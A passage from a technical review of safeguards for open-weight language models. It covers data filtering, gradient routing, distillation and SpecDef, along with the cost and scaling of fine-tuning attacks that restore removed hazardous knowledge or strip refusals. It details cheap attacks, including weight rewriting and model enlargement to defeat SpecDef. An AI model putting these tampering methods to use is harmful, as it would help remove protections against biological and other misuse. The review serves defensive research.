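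The attack was narrow as well. It used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate. Most people fine-tune with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, and rewriting may matter more or less with those. The attack also ran for only about 3% as many steps as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, and it trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers. So we can't tell from it how the filtered model's advantage would have changed over 10,000 steps.

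Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on the original one. Recovery normally means matching an unfiltered model that nobody has attacked, which here scores 52.8%. The rewritten filtered model reached 54.0% on unseen questions in under 300 steps. Some of that score probably came from exam technique, since nearly a third of the WMDP biology questions are easy to guess from the options alone. But the ordinary filtered model had the same chance to learn it and reached only 45.3%.

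The slowed-down unfiltered model still had all its knowledge, but a tester who saw only its learning curve might have concluded that it had none. Slow relearning under one attack is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is missing. This limitation also applies to some extent to the Korean experiment. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and compared the fastest results, which accounts for a difference in overall scale but not for one that varies across the network.

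None of this makes safeguards added after pretraining look better. Rosati and colleagues also rewrote a very small language model that had gone through unlearning, which cut the number of steps to recovery from 280 to 25. That was a single run, but it suggests that unlearning is at least as vulnerable to this rewriting. In their discussion, they are more careful than in their headline claim and say that filtering may well slow attacks, but they reject treating the absence of information as a guarantee.

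Testers can easily account for this by adding weight rewriting to the settings they search over, alongside the learning rate and the batch size. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the 10,000-step attack after rewriting both models' weights so that they learn as fast as possible.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

In practice, filters make mistakes. The model learns from any restricted document that slips through, and a stricter filter discards more useful text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a way around this. The model trains on everything, but the training program directs what the model learns from restricted documents into a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

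In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. When the model trains on a document labelled as restricted, the program sets the gradient to zero for all the ordinary weights, so only the reserved ones change. On some clearly harmless documents, the program switches the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. All other documents train the whole model normally.

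The reserved weights tend to absorb most of what the model learns from restricted documents, even unlabelled ones, because those weights already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

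They then trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles to see how long it would take to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Safeguard | Steps to recovery | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
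| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model lasted as long as the strictly filtered one and seven times as long as the model with unlearning. It also kept more of what it had learned about medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model did, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Part of its resistance may come from being slightly weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the two learning curves converged late in the attack.

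These figures fit the original hypothesis rather well. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To restore what filtering had kept out, the attacker had to supply roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small, separate module for each restricted subject. A single training run yields many versions of the model, with or without virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a specialised programming language. A developer could keep the full version for trusted users and release one with modules removed. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version.

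In tests by Roland and colleagues, a model with a module removed resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model and much better than one with unlearning. But the attack used only 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. In the main experiment, on a model with 800 million weights, each module had trained on about 40 million tokens of its subject, so the attacker had little more than 1% of that. Roland and colleagues say that this is a limited adversary and that a larger attack should be expected to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models. The tests therefore give little evidence about whether removing a module would hold up as well as filtering against a larger attack.

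### Copying a model without its secrets

Filtering and localisation both have to happen during pretraining, but Lee and colleagues found a way to get much of the same benefit for a model that already exists. They apply an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the unwanted knowledge, and then train a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Because those outputs no longer contain the hidden knowledge, the new model doesn't learn it.

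After 500 steps of attack, these copies had relearned much less than models with unlearning alone, and in some cases hardly more than filtered models. The method works less well when the initial unlearning is poor. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the original model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another unlearning method, which maximises the model's uncertainty, did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%, and its copies were also harder to attack.

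Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the model instead of replacing it. They start the copy from

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where θ_unlearned is the model after unlearning, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at zero, nothing changes and the hidden knowledge stays. As α rises, more of the old model disappears, and the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the result resisted attacks as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

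Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little cost. But the evidence comes from much smaller models than those in Deep Ignorance, and from attacks with a twentieth as many fine-tuning steps.

### Training against the subject

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't control how the model answers questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, by having another model rewrite the restricted papers with wrong facts and mixing these into the last phase of training. This didn't work. Relearning was slightly slower on multiple-choice questions, but the false papers often raised scores on other tests, perhaps because even wrong biology showed the models what a biology answer looks like.

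A cruder approach has done better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on some of the medical documents they had removed:

new weights = old weights + rate × gradient

The attack fine-tuned the finished models, which had about a billion weights, on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning. Adding unlearning after pretraining raised that to 0.15 million. Training the model during pretraining to be worse at predicting medical documents raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone. Loss on general text barely changed.

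Testing a model's knowledge only at the end of pretraining can mislead testers. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When they used the same averages for both, the model appeared to have far less medical knowledge at the end of pretraining, but an attack erased almost all of that difference within its first few steps.

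Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and a single GPU could train on that many quickly. Filtering alone lasted for only 0.10 million tokens here, compared with 85 to 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment.

The most likely reason is that each study set the attacker a different target, since the number of tokens a filter withstands depends partly on the test. In the Wikipedia study, the attacker had to match an unfiltered model on Wikipedia biology articles, the same kind of text that model had trained on. In the medical study, the test used PubMed papers, but the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, not specifically on those papers. An attacker could probably catch up with it in part by learning how journal articles are written, without learning much medicine. In Deep Ignorance, the 305 million tokens went towards raising a score on exam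 questions.

A safeguard can also still have some effect after a model crosses such a line. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about eight times the length at which their most resistant model had caught up on PubMed. That model still gave lower probabilities to the right answers on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

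## Does recovery cost more in larger models?

Researchers mostly test safeguards on models with fewer than ten billion parameters because they can't afford to train larger ones. The models that matter most for release decisions can be a hundred times larger. Refusals seem no harder to remove from a larger model. Recovering capabilities in models pretrained on filtered data does cost more as size increases, but findings differ on whether that cost rises faster or slower than the cost of pretraining.

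### Why the growth rate matters

If the attack by O'Brien and colleagues took the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, it would cost about $55,000 against a model that cost $100 million to pretrain. If the share fell by a factor of ten as models grew to that size, the attack would cost about $5,500, and if it rose by a factor of ten, the attack would cost about $550,000.

An attacker also gains more by removing the safeguards from a larger model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated this gain for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights. They multiplied each model's score on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, so a model rated highly only if it had dangerous knowledge and would share it. They then removed the safeguards, for example by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers,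 and measured again. The rating rose more in larger models, as would be expected if refusal training only hides dangerous knowledge, since larger models have more of it.

To tell whether a safeguard gets stronger with size, we need to compare two growth rates. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets out the algebra for the effort that developers spend on safety, and it works equally well for attackers. Suppose the cost of recovery grows with the number of weights N as

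C_recovery = a · N^α

and the cost of pretraining grows as N^β. Recovery as a share of pretraining then grows as N^(α − β), so it rises with size if α is greater than β and falls if α is smaller.

The value of β depends on how much data the larger models are trained on. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, pretraining compute is proportional to N under the 6ND rule, so β is 1. Many researchers instead use "compute-optimal" training, with about 20 tokens per weight. A model ten times larger then also trains on ten times as many tokens and takes a hundred times as much compute, so β is 2.

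### Refusals at 32 and 70 billion weights

Hossain and colleagues ran some of their TamperBench attacks on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack and 64 training examples. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Under a form of jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89.

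The higher scores don't necessarily mean that larger models have weaker refusals. StrongREJECT also measures answer quality, and larger models probably write better answers. But there is no sign that a 70-billion-parameter model needs a larger number of harmful examples than an 8-billion-parameter one.

The attack also stays very cheap. Even if each of the 64 examples were 2,048 tokens long, one pass over them would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a model with 70 billion weights. At the prices and utilisation that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would cost 18 cents, compared with 2 cents for a model with eight billion weights. An attacker would need several GPUs to hold the larger model, but only briefly.

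Hossain and colleagues call these runs preliminary. They measured how harmful the models became but not how many steps it took. Neither of the large models had a tamper-resistant defence.

### Five sizes of filtered protein model

The most direct measurements for filtering come from protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published results for models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each trained on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without a restricted category of proteins. The strictest filter also removed sequences similar to the restricted ones.

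They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the restricted category for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. The attack used about 435,000 sequences, less than a fifth of what the strictest filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Because they usually tested every 500 steps, the amount of training each model needed to recover is given as a range between two checkpoints.

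The table shows the compute needed to restore the strictly filtered models' ability to predict one group of restricted sequences. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the pretraining figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Weights | Pretraining, exaFLOPs | Recovery, exaFLOPs | Share of pretraining | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 284 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% | $1.00–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 1,229 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% | $14–$15 |
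| 3 billion | 5,670 | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–$79 |

The two smallest models had already recovered by the first checkpoint, using less than 0.04 exaFLOPs, or about 13 cents of compute. Recovery was relatively slow on this group of sequences. Another group took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs at 650 million weights.

Recovery took a clearly larger share of pretraining compute at 3 billion weights than at 150 million, but between 650 million and 3 billion the share could have gone up, stayed level or gone down. The researchers tested the largest model at only four checkpoints, and it recovered somewhere between steps 3,000 and 5,000. The compute figures imply that the 650-million-weight model recovered between steps 3,500 and 4,000, which is within that range.

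A second test, which compares the models' predictions with laboratory measurements, gives better evidence that the compute needed for recovery keeps rising with model size. The 650-million-parameter model needed 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs (500 to 1,000 steps) to recover, and the largest model needed 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs (1,000 to 1,500 steps). An attacker interested in this task could still restore the largest model's performance for less than $25.

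Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve more with each step, but they also had a larger gap in loss to close, because unfiltered models improved a lot on the restricted proteins with size and filtered models improved less. With a slightly weaker filter, the gap between the two grew from 0.006 at 8 million weights to 0.173 at 3 billion. This increase more than offset the faster learning.

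Recovery was cheap throughout. Undoing the filter cost less than $80, while pretraining the largest model would cost about $19,000 at the same prices. At 650 million weights, recovery also did little damage to performance on other proteins. The loss on those proteins rose by at most 0.026, while the attack closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on the restricted ones.

### Language models point the other way

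*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, again with medicine as the restricted subject. It compared ordinary document filtering with a method that filters individual tokens. A small classifier marks the medical tokens in each document, and the training program ignores them when it computes the gradient. In one version of the method, the program also replaces them with a placeholder. Filtering by token catches medical passages inside documents about other subjects. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens.

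To measure how much ability the filter removed, they converted losses into compute. Shilov and colleagues used the same approach, because a raw difference in loss is hard to interpret. Lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. The measure is

slowdown = compute used on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

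At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for replacing tokens. The compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size, so a 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million weights. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights.

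Both slowdowns grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, so the language and protein results agree on this point.

But a model with a 7,000-fold slowdown is less than 7,000 times harder to unlock, because the filtered model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and a good deal of biology, and the attacker doesn't have to teach it those again. Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, the opposite of what Maiwald and colleagues found.

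The share fell even faster for models that had gone through unlearning with RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token replacement took 13 times as many. Filtering works better at scale, as Rathi and Radford say, in that it removes more of the ability and its lead over unlearning grows. But relative to the compute used to train the model, it became easier to undo.

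Glarou and Jaggi, who used a similar setup, give token counts for four model sizes. The table compares document filtering alone with their method, which adds training against the subject during pretraining. The shares assume 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

| Weights | Filtering alone, tokens | Share of pretraining | Filtering plus suppression, tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
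| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

With filtering alone, the attacker needed slightly fewer tokens against the largest model than against the smallest, while pretraining grew ninefold, so the share fell by a factor of about twelve. Suppression did much better but still only roughly kept pace with pretraining. (Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't quite comparable with the others.)

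### What could explain the difference

Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set their pretraining budgets. Every protein model trained on the same number of tokens, so β was 1. Both groups working on medicine used compute-optimal training, so β was 2, and recovery compute had to grow faster with model size for its share of pretraining compute to rise.

Between 150 million and 3 billion weights, the compute needed to recover a protein model grew as N to a power between 1.2 and 1.5, where N is the number of weights. This is faster than N but slower than N². If Maiwald and colleagues had given their larger models proportionally more data, and recovery had taken the same compute, they too would have reported that recovery compute fell as a share of training compute.

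With longer pretraining, though, the attacker would probably have had more to restore, and recovery would probably have taken more fine-tuning. At 650 million weights, the gap in loss between the strictly filtered and unfiltered protein models grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps of pretraining to 0.147 after 150,000.

The choice of budget also can't explain all of the difference. The protein attack needed two to four times as many tokens at 650 million weights as at 150 million. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering hardly changed over a similar range, which puts α at about 0.9. That share would not have risen even with a fixed pretraining budget.

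One possible reason is the learning rate. Maiwald and colleagues used the same rate for every size, while both language-model groups chose the best one for each model. A single rate may suit some sizes better than others, which could exaggerate or hide a trend. The tasks also differ. Part of what the medical attack teaches is probably just the style of journal articles, and a large model may need about as much text as a small one to learn that style.

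It would help to train one family of models twice, once on a fixed number of tokens and once on 20 tokens per weight, and run the same tuned attack on both. Until then, the safest conclusion is that larger filtered models cost more dollars to unlock, but nobody knows how that increase compares with the increase in training cost.

### Why these results don't give a scaling law

The protein results are a weak basis for estimating the cost for a frontier model. Only three of the five sizes have a lower limit on the cost, and a line drawn through the results depends heavily on where in each range the true value lies. α could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9 between 150 million and 650 million weights, and anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 between 650 million and 3 billion.

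The line can be extended to a protein model with 300 billion weights, a hundred times more than the largest one trained, and the same 315 billion tokens. Using the lowest slope between the last two sizes, recovery would cost about $1,300, or 0.07% of the cost of pretraining. Using the highest slope between 150 million and 3 billion weights, it would cost about $70,000, or 3.8%. This range is too narrow, because the researchers trained only one model per size and filter, and another random seed might have moved every point.

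The line may not be straight either. Canale proves that if a cost is the sum of several parts that grow at different rates, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast it grows in large ones, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. If recovery costs behave this way, recovery would cost more in large filtered models than tests on small ones suggest.

Rathi and Radford raise the opposite possibility, that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer filtering data for the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to label it.

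A usable forecast would need more model sizes, spanning at least a hundredfold range in number of weights, with several seeds at each size. The researchers would need to tune the attack separately for each size and use closely spaced checkpoints around the point of recovery. Canale notes that most studies of how safety problems change with model size compare only two to five sizes. The researchers should also fit the line without the largest model and check whether it predicts how much fine-tuning that model needs to recover before extending the line further.

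The easiest improvement would be to test more checkpoints. The 5,000-step attack on the largest protein model cost about $79, so repeating it and testing every 100 steps between 3,000 and 5,000 would be far cheaper than pretraining another model. This would show whether the share was still rising at 3 billion weights, but a forecast for frontier models would still have to be checked against much larger filtered models.

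## Can slow recovery be guaranteed mathematically?

Published measurements of the fine-tuning needed for recovery come from attacks that researchers happened to try, so a better attack could lower any of them. A proof could rule out every attack of a stated kind. Nobody has proved a useful guarantee like this for a working language model against a broad range of attacks. In 2026, researchers showed that two natural approaches, slowing down training and removing information, aren't enough on their own to guarantee slow recovery.

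### A definition of recovery time

In their October 2026 paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues define the recovery time of a model under a single attack A as

τ(θ; A) = the first step t at which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

θ is the released weights, θ_t the weights after t steps of the attack, L the loss on the attacker's data, and ε the loss that counts as success. E is an average over the random choices in the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the average loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite. A is a complete attack recipe that specifies which weights to train, the optimiser, the learning rate and how to sample data.

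For a family F of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one:

τ_F(θ) = min over A in F of τ(θ; A)

A certificate is a number B, computed from some property of the released model, with a proof that B ≤ τ_F(θ). A certificate of one step is useless, because the model starts with a loss above ε and so every successful attack takes at least one step.

A certificate of slow recovery is meaningful only if it specifies the family of attacks, F, that it covers. In the February 2026 comparison of defences, TAR withstood all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate but only 66 at the highest. Its recovery time is therefore more than 510 steps if F contains only the low-rate attack, but about 66 if F also contains the high-rate attack. If F contains every possible change to the weights, the recovery time is one step for any defence, because an attacker can replace the weights with those of an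 unguarded model.

The definition counts only training steps after any preparation, so an attacker who spent a week rewriting the weights and then trained for one step would have a recovery time of one step. Sakamoto and colleagues' definition, which measures recovery time in GPU-hours, would include that week.

Averaging the loss can also hide successful attacks. Suppose half of all runs reach a loss of zero and the other half stay at 2. The average is 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the recovery time is infinite, even though an attacker who ran the attack five times would have a 97% chance of at least one success. A certificate for attackers who can retry would have to cover the luckiest runs too.

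### How curvature sets the speed of training

Most attempts at a guarantee start from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½cw², the curvature is c and the gradient is cw. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies w by 1 − ηc.

Let the learning rate η be 0.1 and start at w = 1. If c is 1, w shrinks by a tenth at every step and falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. If c is 100, each step multiplies w by −9, so w goes from 1 to −9, 81 and −729, and training diverges. To avoid this, the attacker has to lower the learning rate below 2/c = 0.02.

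With only one weight, a steep curvature c hardly slows the attacker, because a learning rate of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step. The delay appears when the same learning rate must also train a second weight with a lower curvature. If c is 100 and the second curvature is 1, the learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the second weight by only 1% per step, so it takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value. Without the steep direction, the attacker could have used a learning rate of 1 and finished in one step.

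For a model with many weights, the smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change. If the weights move a distance d, the gradient changes by at most L · d. The standard safe learning rate is 1/L. In the February 2026 paper on SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues use two classical results about how many steps gradient descent then takes. If D is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero, ordinary gradient descent reaches a gradient no larger than g within

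(L · D / g)² steps

For a bowl-shaped loss, an accelerated method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov gets within ε of the lowest loss in about

D · √(2L / ε) steps

Doubling L quadruples the first number and raises the second by about 41%.

But both formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps an attacker needs, and a defender needs a lower bound. In the one-weight example, raising c from 1 to 100 makes the first formula's bound 10,000 times larger, yet an attacker who adjusts the learning rate still needs only one step. Optimisation theory does have lower bounds, but they apply to the hardest loss function with a given L, and a released model's loss may be much easier to optimise.

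Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work that relied on the condition number κ, the steepest curvature divided by the gentlest. For small learning rates, they prove a limit in the right direction, which has roughly this form:

remaining gap ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^t × starting gap − (a weighted sum of squared gradients along the way)

The gap is the distance between the current loss and the lowest possible one. If κ is large, the first term stays high for a long time. But if the gradients are large, the second term can cancel the first, and the formula guarantees nothing. This is why the BECON defence is also designed to make the harmful gradients small.

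An experiment that tested the parts of BECON separately supports this. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Without a defense, 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's replies to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number alone lowered that to 20.1%, flattening the gradients alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

Their proof doesn't guarantee slow recovery for a language model. It assumes that the loss function curves upwards in every direction and that the attacker computes each gradient on the whole dataset, and neither is true of ordinary fine-tuning. It also depends on the gradients during the attack, which the defender can't measure before release.

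### SpecDef

Under these formulas, a defender could slow an attacker in a few ways. One is to find weights from which gradient descent gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights are rare in large networks, hard to find and often easy to escape by adding random noise. Increasing the distance D is also difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. Rosati and colleagues therefore chose to raise L.

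Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, changes the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the stretch factors. SpecDef picks a few layers and multiplies the largest singular values in each by a factor α. It then inserts an extra layer next to each altered layer to shrink the same directions by the same factor. If the original layer tripled some quantity and α is 10,000, the altered layer multiplies it by 30,000 and the extra layer divides the result by 10,000. The model's outputs stay the same, apart from rounding errors.

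Training does change, because the gradient for one layer depends on the size of the others. Rosati and colleagues prove that the steepest curvature of the loss is at least as large as a product that includes the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix and two factors for how well neighbouring parts of the network line up with that matrix. If they line up badly, the guaranteed curvature can be close to zero, so in practice the defender chooses the layers and α by trial and error.

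SpecDef is meant to leave the attacker with no usable learning rate. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models don't learn below a rate of about 10⁻⁶, because the updates are too small to have an effect. If the curvature is so high that training diverges at every rate above 10⁻⁶, ordinary fine-tuning fails at any learning rate. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds.

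They first tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been made to unlearn hazardous biology with another method. They altered 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then tried to retrain the model on the biology at five learning rates. The table shows the average final score on WMDP's biology questions at the lowest and highest rates. They stopped each run when the model scored above 60% or when training diverged, which they defined as a doubling of the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text).

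| α | Lowest learning rate | 30 times the lowest | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no SpecDef) | 61.6% | 65.1% | None |
| 1,000 | 42.4% | 21.8% | At least one at the lowest rate, all at the highest |
| 10,000 | 20.4% | 19.0% | All |
| 1 million | 21.6% | 18.4% | All |

With α at 10,000 or more, the attack broke the model at every learning rate, usually within about ten steps. Before the attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on four general benchmarks by at most about one percentage point, even with α at one billion.

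Setting α too low can speed up an attack. In a LoRA attack on the 20-billion-parameter model, reaching a score of 60% took 580 steps without SpecDef. With SpecDef and α at 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 16 steps with an average score of 67%, although at least one diverged. Steeper gradients help an attacker as long as training stays stable. How high α must be also depends on the attack. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, some runs still succeeded with α at 10,000, and all runs diverged only when α was one million.

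They also tried Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian, optimisers that adapt to the shape of the loss in more sophisticated ways. Muon did best against SpecDef, but it diverged in every run with α set to 100,000.

An attacker whose run diverges can start again with a smaller learning rate, so divergence isn't quite the same as slow recovery. The tests on Llama tried no learning rate below 10⁻⁶. The best evidence for slowing comes from a toy problem, in which a tiny network learned to tell two intertwined spirals apart. When Rosati and colleagues retuned the Adam optimiser after applying SpecDef, the best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and the network's accuracy after 1,000 passes over the data fell from 81% to 65%.

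SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which gives ordinary users a reason to undo it. It might still stop people from removing a safeguard by accident.

### What an informed attacker has to pay

Rosati and colleagues then prove a limit on their own method. Let M be the largest singular value in the defended weight matrices. An attacker who knows what the defender did can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

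by making the model about k times as large, without changing its outputs. If M is one million, doubling the model's size brings it down to 1,000, tripling brings it down to 100, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10. The defender gains little from a larger multiplier, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the enlargement that the attacker needs.

They tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, with SpecDef applied to all its layers. Undoing the defence took a model about four times as large with α at 100,000, six times as large with α at one million, and ten times as large with α at ten million. These multiples are relative to the model with SpecDef's own extra layers, which had already more than doubled its size. The required size grew faster than expected from the formula alone, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. For the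 largest model, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

That isn't much of an obstacle. If a tenfold larger model makes each step ten times as expensive, a $2.50 attack costs $25.

The attacker may need less than this, because the theorem gives an enlargement that is sufficient but doesn't prove that it is necessary. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that need fewer resources are unlikely, but they also admit that SpecDef isn't built to be secure against someone who recognises it. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can use negligible resources to detect and reverse defences based on equivalent ways of writing the same weights.

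### Which defences the limit covers

The theorem covers defences that slow training by raising the curvature while keeping the model's outputs the same. A companion theorem shows that, in a standard network, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, because the inputs have a maximum size and common activation functions have limited slopes. These assumptions might not hold for an unusual architecture.

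Rosati and colleagues go further and claim that any method that maximises the training time for unsafe goals is vulnerable to their attack. This depends on their argument that only curvature can lengthen training, which is partly a review of earlier research, not a proof. BECON, for example, uses a different mechanism, flat gradients. Rosati and colleagues expect flattening to be even easier to defeat because a flat loss allows larger learning rates, and BECON did weaken quickly at higher rates in its developers' tests.

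The theorem also largely doesn't cover filtering the pretraining data. The attack restores the speed at which the model would have learned without the defence. If a filtered model learns virology slowly because it has never read any, restoring its ordinary training speed doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

The deep, narrow parts that Sakamoto and colleagues put into a network avoid the limit, because they make each training step more expensive and don't rely on a larger number of steps. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that this multiplies the GPU-hours for fine-tuning by at least a constant times

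d / r

where d is the width of the model's internal representation of each token and r is the width of the narrow parts. If d is 4,096 and r is 64, the ratio is 64, though the unknown constant could make the real factor smaller.

This is a certificate in the sense defined above, but it covers only one attacker, a "naive" one who stores every intermediate result. The proof also assumes that the locked model needs as many training tokens as the original and that a GPU's speed is proportional to the number of examples it can hold at once. In experiments, Sakamoto and colleagues tried several cleverer attacks, and none brought the compute needed for fine-tuning back down to a low level, but the proof does not cover those attacks.

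Rosati and colleagues conclude that guarantees against determined attackers will have to come from other protections, and they suggest hardware that checks what software it is running and encryption that lets people use a model without being able to change it. A model that depends on either would no longer be open in the usual sense.

### Removing information

A different route to a guarantee starts from what the model knows. If the weights contain no information about a dangerous subject, it seems to follow that an attacker must need a long time to put it back. The October 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues tests this idea using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

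I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference between them. For example, the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A photograph of the landed coin removes all of it, so the mutual information between toss and photograph is one bit. It would be zero if the photograph showed some other, unrelated coin.

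For filtering, one can consider the mutual information between a randomly drawn set of harmful documents and the finished weights. It is zero if the filter removes all of those documents, because they then have no influence on training. For unlearning, one can consider the mutual information between the right answers to the restricted questions and the model's activations. If it is zero, no probe can predict the answers from the activations better than guessing.

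Neither quantity changes when someone rewrites the weights in an equivalent form. Anyone who knows the rewriting rule can recover the old weights from the new ones, so both versions contain the same information. Training speed does change, however. If the rewriting multiplies one set of weights by 10 and divides another by 10, gradient descent behaves as if the learning rate were 100 times smaller for the first set and 100 times larger for the second.

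The rescaling of the Deep Ignorance models is one example. In a smaller test, Rosati and colleagues wrote a language model with 14 million weights in six forms that gave identical outputs before training. They then trained each form to memorise the same 128 random associations, presented in the same order. This took between 865 and 1,825 steps, depending on the form.

A certificate based only on mutual information must give the same number to all equivalent versions of a model, and therefore can't guarantee more steps than the fastest version takes. This guarantee would still be useful if even the fastest version were slow, so Rosati and colleagues constructed a case in which that version is as fast as possible.

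Let the input X be either −1 or +1, let the right answer be X itself, and let the model compute a · X with the single weight a set to 0. The model outputs 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to exactly 1, and the model is then right every time. The weight a can also sit beside other weights that do something useful and have trained only on safe data. Such a model is perfectly filtered, has zero mutual information by both measures, and recovers in one step. No certificate based on these quantities alone can promise more than that.

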